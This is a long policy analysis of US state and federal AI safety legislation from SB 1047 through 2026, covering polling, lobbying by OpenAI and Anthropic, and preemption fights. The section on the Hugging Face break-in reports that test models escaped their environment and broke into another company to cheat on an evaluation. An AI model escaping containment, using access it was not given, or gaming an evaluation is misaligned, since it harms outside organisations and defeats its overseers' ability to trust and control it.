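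The concessions did little to reduce opposition. In its August 2024 *Floor Alert*, the California Chamber of Commerce told Assembly members that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill. The Senate had first passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. According to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the Senate approved the weaker version at the end of August by 29 votes to 9.

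### What voters told pollsters

Most polls found that Californians supported the bill, but the results depended heavily on who wrote the question. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favors regulation, ran several of them. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), from July, described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It presented supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, followed by opponents' concern that small and open-source developers would suffer most. Fifty-nine percent of respondents supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it.

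In an August poll, the Chamber of Commerce told respondents that burdensome rules like SB 1047 might drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. The poll found 28 percent in favor of the bill and 46 percent against it. Wiener called it a push poll, meaning one designed to produce a particular answer, and a Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill told The American Prospect that the question was badly biased.

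AIPI tried to settle the matter by drafting another poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that more than six in ten voters still supported it. USC's *State poll* (2024), a university survey with no stake in the outcome, put support at 56.9 percent and opposition at 14.7 percent. The Chamber's result therefore looks like the outlier. Still, the wording of a question could turn a large majority into a minority, which suggests that many people had no firm opinion, and none of these figures measure how many would have changed their vote over the bill.

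The polls are also evidence against the idea that Anthropic was trying to win public approval. In early August, AIPI asked voters about the changes Anthropic wanted, and voters preferred the stronger bill. AIPI's press release on that poll listed Anthropic among the big technology companies lobbying against passage. If Anthropic had mainly wanted voters' approval that summer, it could have endorsed the bill as it stood.

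### Newsom's veto

In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom objected chiefly to the bill's use of size as a measure of danger. He wrote that a small, specialized model might be as dangerous as a large one, so a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

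The Chamber had made much the same argument in August, when it called the bill both too broad and too narrow. The argument has some merit, because a state agency could have revised the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed, and the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less. But Wiener had set a high minimum to spare start-ups, and Newsom did not explain how a law could cover small models without burdening the innovation he wanted to protect.

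Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. His position left room for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Anthropic (2025) endorsed a year later, citing the lessons of SB 1047.

### Did the supporters want to burden their rivals?

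Some critics of AI regulation feared that it would protect a few large developers from competition. A July 2024 Fortune report named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta as companies that might benefit. Andreessen Horowitz similarly argued that large companies could hand the paperwork to "armies of lawyers" while start-ups paid outside counsel.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which weakens the claim that it favored the largest AI companies over start-ups. Its cost threshold also exempted most start-ups. The narrower claim that the bill favored Anthropic over some of its rivals is harder to dismiss. Anthropic already had a safety protocol, had applied it to two product launches, and complained that some competitors had none. Unlike Meta, it did not depend on open models. The bill would therefore have cost Anthropic less than some of its rivals, which is the condition for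 a strategy of raising rivals' costs.

Anthropic's list of amendments suggests that this was not its main aim. It asked the state to leave the content of protocols to each company, which would have made compliance cheaper for the laggards too, and it asked for a generous allowance for fine-tuning, which would have helped smaller companies. But it also wanted more time to report incidents and weaker protection for whistleblowers, and it opposed customer checks that would have fallen on cloud companies such as Amazon, one of its investors. Most of this looks like a company bargaining for a lighter version of a law it could accept. Anthropic also risked little with its August letter, which committed it to nothing if Newsom vetoed the bill.

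Musk's motives for supporting the bill are harder to judge. A law that slowed every large developer might have helped xAI, which had started late. But his support was also consistent with his earlier public position, since he had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

### Did the opponents simply want to avoid liability?

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, told The Markup that the companies feared liability, which was "alien to tech." The Nation (2024) argued that the industry's resistance showed its earlier calls for regulation were insincere. OpenAI was an obvious target for this criticism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for regulation in May 2023.

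The opponents' own letters give this reading considerable support. In its veto request of September 6, 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce complained of "untenable liability risks", and Andreessen Horowitz devoted a section of its letter to new civil liability. The firm also explained that contracts usually limit what customers can recover from software developers, and the bill would have weakened that kind of protection. Some opponents also exaggerated the danger. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) found that they had misdescribed the perjury provision, the shutdown requirement and the range of developers covered.

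Yet Andreessen Horowitz was right about the scope of the shutdown duty. Wiener had said that it covered only models under a developer's control, but the bill's definition did not then include that limit for original models, and legislators later added it. Meta's objection also went beyond the size of a possible fine, since a duty of care over altered copies might have ended open releases altogether, including some that did more good than harm. Politicians with no product to protect, such as Representatives Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, also opposed the bill.

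Anthropic and the Chamber disagreed most about liability. Anthropic wanted developers to share responsibility after a catastrophe and disliked enforcement before one, whereas the Chamber objected to holding developers responsible for what third parties did. Anthropic's position was stricter on paper but less risky for developers than it sounds, because a company can lose no more than it owns, and a catastrophe could do far more damage than that.

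The liability explanation fits OpenAI least well, since Kwon's letter never mentioned liability. He may have sincerely preferred federal rules, but that preference was also convenient for OpenAI. The three federal bills he said OpenAI supported would, by his own description, have backed a government safety institute, research resources and AI education. None of this required OpenAI to do anything, and Congress had largely put off AI legislation until after the 2024 elections.

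## State safety laws after SB 1047, and OpenAI's change of position

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California enacted a narrower AI safety law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. OpenAI lobbied against the California law, endorsed the Illinois one, and by September 2026 wanted California to go further. Anthropic backed both laws, but it raised concerns that led to changes in the Illinois bill and negotiated an exemption from a California law on chatbots.

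### What the three laws require

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as following the same template. Their main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the computing threshold in SB 1047. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and they must follow it. SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Illinois uses the same figures.

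SB 1047 would have barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The newer laws leave that judgment to the company and penalize it for breaking its own published rules. This approach is close to what Anthropic requested in July 2024.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
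| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | None | Accounts differ | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The law firm ZwillGen gives California's maximum as $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that just meets the threshold. Under SB 1047, a company that spent $100 million on computing power for a model would have risked a $10 million penalty for a first violation. Illinois can fine companies up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate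 Frontier AI* (2026), and only its attorney general can bring a case.

Illinois differs most on audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have expertise in frontier models and no financial conflict of interest. The company must post a summary of the findings and a redacted report. But the auditor checks only whether the company did what it promised, which NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls relatively modest. Some existing frameworks, it notes, promise only that a company "may" consult outside experts, and an auditor could not find that a company had broken such a promise.

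### Who supported the laws and who weakened them

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. In September 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters. All the opponents it listed were business groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it.

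OpenAI was not on that list, but it lobbied against the bill, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Meta reportedly did too. In August 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to Newsom that California should not pass AI rules that could drive start-ups out of the state, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). That argument has little force against the law Newsom signed, since few start-ups earn $500 million a year.

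An earlier draft of SB 53 also required outside audits, starting in 2030. The Assembly committee said the delay would give the new auditing business time to grow. The final law has no such requirement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken the bill. Calvin was an interested party, but Politico concluded that OpenAI's lobbyists had substantial input and that the result largely matched what the company wanted. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one company had shaped the governor's decisions.

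While SB 53 was pending, OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin for documents, including communications about the bill. It also subpoenaed several other nonprofits that had criticized the company. Jason Kwon, who had written OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, said in October 2025 that the demands were part of the company's defense against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from restructuring, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics.

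A company has a legitimate interest in learning whether an opponent in court is paying for briefs filed against it. That interest explains OpenAI's questions about Musk's money much better than its questions about a state safety bill. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, but criticizing the company probably became more expensive either way, because small nonprofits must pay lawyers to answer a subpoena.

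New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act than the one that took effect. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Calvin attributes much of the weakening to pressure from OpenAI on Hochul. Lehane told Politico that he and his colleagues had been especially successful working through the governors of New York and California, who worried about losing the AI industry's money.

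Accounts differ on whether New York's law kept its audit requirement. The NYU Stern Center writes that negotiators removed the audits after heavy influence from industry. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that New York still requires one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. On either account, New York requires less auditing than Illinois later did.

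In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, and only five senators voted against it. TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make subjective judgments without any national standard. NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association also opposed the bill. According to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, from the local news site Rewind 93.5, some late amendments answered concerns that Anthropic and others had about auditors' qualifications, the scope of an audit and the protection of proprietary information. Legislators also postponed the audits and stated that the law gave private citizens no right to sue.

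Calvin had expected OpenAI to ask Illinois to copy California and New York and leave out the audits. He told Politico that the company's endorsement was a pleasant surprise and looked like a deliberate reset.

### The split over liability in Illinois

A month before OpenAI endorsed SB 315, it backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, that Anthropic opposed. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, had introduced the bill in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). It would have protected a frontier developer from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety plan and not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

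*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes an Anthropic lobbyist who called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI argued that it would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The legal experts Munis interviewed sided with Anthropic on the substance. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's state of mind does not usually matter in law when a highly dangerous activity causes harm. Gabriel Weil of Touro University thought the developers would get near-total protection in exchange for very little.

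A version of the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly included an even easier route. A developer with a suitable safety protocol could meet a central requirement by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety and security rules, or by making a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. In his 2025 letter, Lehane had asked Newsom for a similar provision. OpenAI (2026) says it was the first American company to sign the EU's code of practice, so it might have qualified without doing anything new.

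Anthropic had also signed the code, so the bill's liability shield would presumably have protected it from the same ruinous lawsuits. Arguing against its own interest would be strong evidence of conviction if the bill had been likely to pass, but the experts thought it was not, so Anthropic gave up little by opposing it.

Anthropic's preferred bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. It would have cost OpenAI more than Anthropic, because many teenagers use ChatGPT and Anthropic does not allow users under 18. A company can reasonably think developers should pay for harm to children, but this bill would also have raised a rival's costs.

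The two companies had disagreed about who should pay after a catastrophe, but in May they agreed on SB 315, which deals mostly with what a developer must disclose and verify beforehand.

### Reverse federalism

OpenAI's support for SB 315 was part of a plan that Lehane calls "reverse federalism". Under this plan, large states pass matching laws that together act as a national standard, which Congress eventually adopts. Illinois legislators estimated that their state, California and New York made up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Developers would be unlikely to build a separate safety program for the rest of the country, so these three states could in practice set the rules nationwide.

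Lehane told Politico that he had modeled the plan on the technology industry's work on data privacy. Congress never passed a general privacy law, and lobbyists persuaded many states to pass nearly identical ones instead. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as giveaways, particularly because people could not sue over violations. The comparison fits the frontier safety laws fairly well, since they also leave enforcement to the state. Lehane said that, unlike the privacy lobbyists, OpenAI wanted relatively strong rules.

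The plan was a large change from OpenAI's position the previous year. In March 2025 OpenAI had proposed that companies working voluntarily with a federal AI safety institute get relief from state safety rules. Lehane said the attraction was not having to "go through the state stuff", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). Later that year he wrote sympathetically about a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

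OpenAI changed its method more than its goal. Its June 2026 policy agenda supports the state laws, but it also supports federal preemption of state laws on the same frontier risks once Congress has passed a comprehensive framework. States could then no longer add their own requirements on those risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes a blueprint, which OpenAI published that week, for writing the recent state laws into federal law.

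On July 15, Lehane (2026) set out the plan's limits in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He wanted states to agree on published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep", meaning extra provisions that would make the laws diverge, and "mission creep", meaning states taking on national security or highly technical reviews. A state that judged for itself whether a model was safe to release would depart from the plan.

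Critics say that the plan is inconsistent with donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to the Leading the Future network, which wants to override state rules. The network also opposed Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, which OpenAI says it supported. In June 2026 OpenAI stated that it neither directed the network nor had visibility into its operations. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the company, says that statement conflicts with a Wall Street Journal report that Lehane took part in early conversations about the need to promote industry-friendly policies.

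An executive's donations are separate from the company's, and taking part in early conversations is different from running a super PAC. The two efforts also don't necessarily conflict, since OpenAI and the network both eventually want a single national standard. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that OpenAI's apparently contradictory positions make sense if its real concern is who writes the rules. OpenAI and the network would conflict if Congress tried to override state laws without imposing comparable duties, because OpenAI's stated policy is to support an override only as part of a comprehensive federal framework.

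OpenAI has also been selective about which state proposals it supports. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that the company was silent about a proposal in Florida, where the attorney general wanted criminal sanctions for AI companies.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, two models OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly searching for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, and within days Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar ones.

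The break-in, the most prominent AI safety failure of the year, did not trigger SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's finding that the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules then in force. The law was written largely with biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure in mind, so its reporting duty mainly covers death, injury and loss of control that puts people in danger, whereas these models had stolen information.

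On August 21 OpenAI asked California to close the gap by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to request changes to the law. But the request was quite narrow. It wanted developers to watch for incidents in which a model could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly, but it doesn't cover an escape that harmed nobody outside the company.

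The legislature's session was due to end ten days later, which left very little time to amend SB 53. OpenAI could therefore take credit for the request without much risk of having to comply soon. But it had already begun to add its own monitoring and stronger isolation, and it said these safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

On September 9 Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, endorsed four more California bills:

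- SB 813 set up a process for the state to approve independent organizations that assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 required AI auditors to register and to meet standards of independence and transparency.
- SB 1119 required age checks, parental controls and independent audits for companion chatbots that children might use.
- AB 1864 required companies that make synthetic DNA, or the machines that produce it, to follow federal screening standards, as a protection against biological attacks.

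Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in its models' abilities. He did not say which ones. The endorsement of SB 813 shows the change most clearly, because in July he had wanted federal experts to handle technical reviews. He still preferred federal assessments, but now thought California could help build the system while Congress delayed.

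The same post says OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. That is true of its position in 2026 but leaves out the lobbying in 2025.

At least three of the four bills became law. Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, the day after Lehane's post, and WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that AB 1405 and SB 813 were also enacted. All four had already passed the legislature when Lehane endorsed them, so his support came too late to change legislators' votes. It could still have influenced the governor, whose office he had described as having final responsibility.

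### Negotiating Adam's Law

OpenAI took a larger part in the chatbot law. Adam's Law appears to be SB 1119, since Newsom signed both on the same day and both protect children who use chatbots. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. A wrongful-death lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT coached him.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, negotiated with the bill's authors. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, quotes an unnamed source who described moments of intense negotiation but could not disclose the disputed points. OpenAI said its role was to explain how its models worked and how a chatbot differed from a social media feed. It also said Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon had been "equally involved".

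The law requires chatbot companies to provide crisis support, verify ages and limit advertising aimed at children. It also makes them liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harmful output, such as encouragement of self-harm or emotional manipulation that isolates children from friends and family. WilmerHale says SB 1119 lets an injured child, or a parent acting for the child, sue. Such lawsuits could cost a company with a large young audience much more than the fixed penalties in the frontier safety laws.

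Anthropic persuaded legislators to exempt it on the grounds that it does not allow users under 18. The exemption is easy to defend, since requiring parental controls makes little sense for a company that excludes children. But it also meant that Anthropic, which is known for supporting safety laws, avoided this one, while OpenAI accepted duties that affected a popular consumer product.

### Why OpenAI changed its position

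The Hugging Face break-in cannot explain all of OpenAI's change of position, although the company's most quoted request came after it. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that the company was open to a coordinated approach led by the states. In May, about two months before it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, including its audits.

Lehane's own account of the earlier shift is more convincing. He told Politico that Democratic states were going to regulate AI anyway, and that the only question was how. Congress had meanwhile failed to stop them. A company that can't prevent such laws has good reason to help write them, whether or not its views on safety have changed.

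The break-in helps explain what happened in August and September. OpenAI's request closely matched the incident, and within two months Lehane went from warning states about technical reviews to endorsing a state system for approving assessors. OpenAI may have learned something from watching its models attack another company. It also needed to show officials and customers that it was dealing with the problem, and a rule for the whole industry would make the hack look less like one company's carelessness. Similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta gave some support to the view that the problem was not OpenAI's alone.

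Lawsuits probably influenced OpenAI's position most on the chatbot law. OpenAI was already defending itself in court over Raine's death, and fighting a bill named after him would have been awkward. But a company that mainly wanted to avoid being sued would hardly welcome a law that gives families a new way to sue. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is better evidence that it worried about liability, and in that case the worry led it to seek weaker rules.

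Lehane has spoken openly about public pressure, telling Politico that a government role in safety "gives confidence to the public" and that strong rules could help halt or reverse growing opposition to AI. On this view, regulation is partly marketing for the whole industry. It would also help OpenAI more than most AI companies, given the size of ChatGPT's audience.

The planned stock listing is a weaker explanation. Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests that the request to California could help OpenAI show investors that it takes safety seriously, and investors tend to like predictable rules. But they also like low costs, so the listing could just as easily have pushed the company to oppose new duties. Nobody has produced evidence that it affected the decision.

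Several critics think OpenAI simply endorsed rules it could already meet. The Next Web argues that well-funded labs already do everything OpenAI asked Congress to require, so the requirements would burden smaller companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a similar concern that tougher rules could protect OpenAI's lead. The revenue threshold weakens the argument about start-ups, as does Lehane's request that Congress limit safety requirements to a handful of well-resourced labs. The argument is stronger for large rivals, because once OpenAI had paid for monitoring and accepted delays to its research, it was at a disadvantage against any frontier developer that had not, and a law could make those developers do the same.

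That motive could outlast the embarrassment over the hack, since OpenAI will want its competitors to bear the same costs as long as it does. The company also seems to expect to be involved in state politics for a long time. Curi (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that in September it hired three more people, with experience in both parties, to work on state policy.

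## The fight over federal preemption, 2025 to June 2026

Between May 2025 and June 2026, members of Congress and the White House made five attempts to override state AI laws. Most of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, wanted some kind of override, but they disagreed about what Congress should require of developers before it took power away from the states.

| Attempt | Effect on state law | Federal duties for developers in return | Status in June 2026 |
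| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium, May–July 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws | None | Removed by the Senate |
| Defense bill, November 2025 | Override of state AI laws, with the scope unsettled | None settled | Failed |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits against states and limits on their federal grants | None, though one agency was to consider a disclosure rule | In force |
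| White House framework, March 2026 | Ban on state regulation of AI development | Few, mostly to protect children | Proposal to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Safety frameworks, audits and penalties | Discussion draft |

### What OpenAI and Google requested

On March 13, 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House a voluntary partnership run by the Commerce Department (Lehane, 2025). Companies that joined would share what they knew about AI risks. In return they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". OpenAI cited SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier, as an example of such a rule. It acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could preempt state laws.

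Lehane justified the plan by citing 781 AI bills that state legislators had proposed that year. But many state AI bills dealt with deepfakes, hiring and other matters far from frontier safety, so the preemption he described would not have affected much of that legislation. It would mainly have helped the largest developers, and only those that chose to cooperate.

Google also asked for federal preemption that month, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*.

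### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans soon went much further by putting a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban exempted criminal laws but came with no federal rules to replace the state ones. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200 laws that the ban would have blocked, from restrictions on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

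The Senate was using a budget procedure that excludes most provisions unrelated to the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal broadband grants. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, states would have had to comply to receive additional grants. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, thought the wording probably put the entire $42.5 billion program at risk, not just the $500 million the bill added. If so, few states could have afforded to reject the condition.

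Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with more exemptions, then abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The 99-1 vote exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz voted to remove his own measure once the deal had collapsed, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Senator Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment, said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that senators could now work together on a federal framework.

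The ban was a top priority for Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Fred Humphries, Microsoft's head of US government affairs, warned of 50 states with 50 conflicting approaches to AI safety. Perrigo and Chow (2025) noted after the vote that OpenAI and Google had previously argued for blocking state regulation. Companies mostly left the lobbying to trade associations, so it is hard to tell how strongly each wanted this particular ban.

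Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed the moratorium in a New York Times op-ed in June 2025. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him calling it "far too blunt an instrument" because AI might change the world within two years. He worried that states would be unable to act while Washington had no policy of its own. But he called the motives behind it understandable and suggested that a national transparency standard could supersede state laws. The standard would require developers to publish their policies for testing models and reducing risks.

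Amodei was therefore objecting to preemption without a standard. The standard he proposed would have required little change from Anthropic, which already published the results of its safety studies. The difference from OpenAI's March proposal was fairly small. Both companies were willing to see state safety rules overridden, OpenAI in exchange for voluntary cooperation and Anthropic in exchange for mandatory disclosure.

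### David Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that people should be both optimistic about AI and appropriately afraid of it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto czar, responded on X that Anthropic was pursuing a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He also said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

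Amodei replied a week later in a public statement that Anthropic had long preferred a uniform federal approach over a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the revenue threshold that spared smaller companies from SB 53's main duties. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

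Amodei's reply answers the claim about start-ups well. Sacks's claim about the state frenzy is also weak. Legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills by early July 2025, two months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and many had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. But Amodei's points about start-ups do not rule out an advantage over large rivals, and his statement could not settle whether Anthropic's warnings were sincere.

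The exchange does show that Anthropic's position was hurting its relations with the administration, which controlled federal contracts and export rules. If the company wanted favors from government, it was trading the administration's goodwill for that of a few state governments.

### The defense bill and the $600 billion estimate

In November 2025 congressional leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups supported a moratorium, and S&P Global (2025) mentions the defense bill and an executive order as possible routes. The attempt failed, according to *Statement* (Jones, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that opposes preemption.

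The main argument for preemption was that companies could not reasonably comply with 50 sets of rules. That month, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

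CCIA attributed $39 billion of this to cheaper contracts. It expected the government to spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years, and it cited its own finding that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive. It assumed, without offering evidence, that uniform rules would increase contractors' use of AI by 20 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives a productivity gain of 3 percent, which CCIA applied to the $1.3 trillion to get $39 billion.

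The other $561 billion was extra tax revenue, which CCIA estimated using a method that is much harder to defend. CCIA took a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. It attributed that entire gain to preemption and applied the usual federal tax share of 17.3 percent. This calculation assumes that AI would add nothing to GDP through 2035 if states kept their laws, although CCIA claimed in the accompanying text only that adoption would likely slow.

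If preemption instead increased the economic gain from AI by a fifth, in line with CCIA's assumption about contractors, it would account for one-sixth of the final gain, or about $94 billion in taxes. The total savings would then be about $133 billion. That figure still leaves out any harm the state laws would have prevented. Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, reached a total of up to $269 billion in another version of the calculation.

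The patchwork argument doesn't depend on this estimate. CCIA counted 131 AI laws that states enacted in 2025, and a company that sells hiring software nationwide may have trouble complying with several of them. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a survey in which 65 percent of small businesses were concerned about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws, but the survey didn't measure that cost. His example of an expensive rule, a California privacy regulation projected to cost businesses over half a billion dollars, involves one strict state rather than a conflict between states.

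The argument is weakest for frontier safety, where California, New York and Illinois ended up with similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practices became law. Frontier developers could reasonably worry about future state laws, but they had little reason to complain that the existing ones conflicted.

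### Executive Order 14365

With Congress unwilling to act, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Since he could not repeal state laws himself, he relied on lawsuits and federal money. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave officials these instructions:

- The attorney general was to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the grounds that they interfered with interstate commerce.
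- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose access to broadband money not needed for building networks, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies were to consider withholding discretionary grants from states that kept such laws and would not promise to stop enforcing them.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
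- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law against deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful output.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft legislation, and told them not to propose overriding lawful state rules on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI. These exceptions applied only to the proposed legislation, so the order did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

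The first test came on April 9, 2026, when Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination when businesses use AI in decisions about hiring, lending, housing and health care. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later and that Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later, the court blocked enforcement entirely. Colorado legislators then advanced a bill to replace the act with a narrower law.

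Jung counts this as the task force's first win. It came partly because the act had not yet taken effect and Colorado was already likely to amend it. Still, xAI got relief from a state law with the federal government's help. This does not necessarily contradict Musk's 2024 endorsement of SB 1047, because that bill dealt with catastrophes and Colorado's law with discrimination.

### The White House framework of March 2026

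The legislative proposal that Trump had requested appeared on March 20, 2026. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, writes that it would bar states from regulating AI development, penalizing developers when someone else used a model unlawfully, or unduly burdening people who used AI for something that was legal without it. States would keep their zoning powers, their rules for government use of AI, and "laws of general applicability" that protect children and consumers.

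Kraus points out that those last words might have protected only laws that happen to apply to AI, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, and left laws written specifically for chatbots open to preemption. He also thinks SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework was more likely to be preempted than its requirement to report incidents, because the first concerns how companies build their models.

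The proposal would have placed few new duties on developers. The White House wanted parental controls and some protections for children, but it told Congress not to create a new AI regulator. It asked for little on catastrophic risk beyond more expertise at national security agencies. Kraus concludes that a law following the proposal exactly would be highly friendly to industry.

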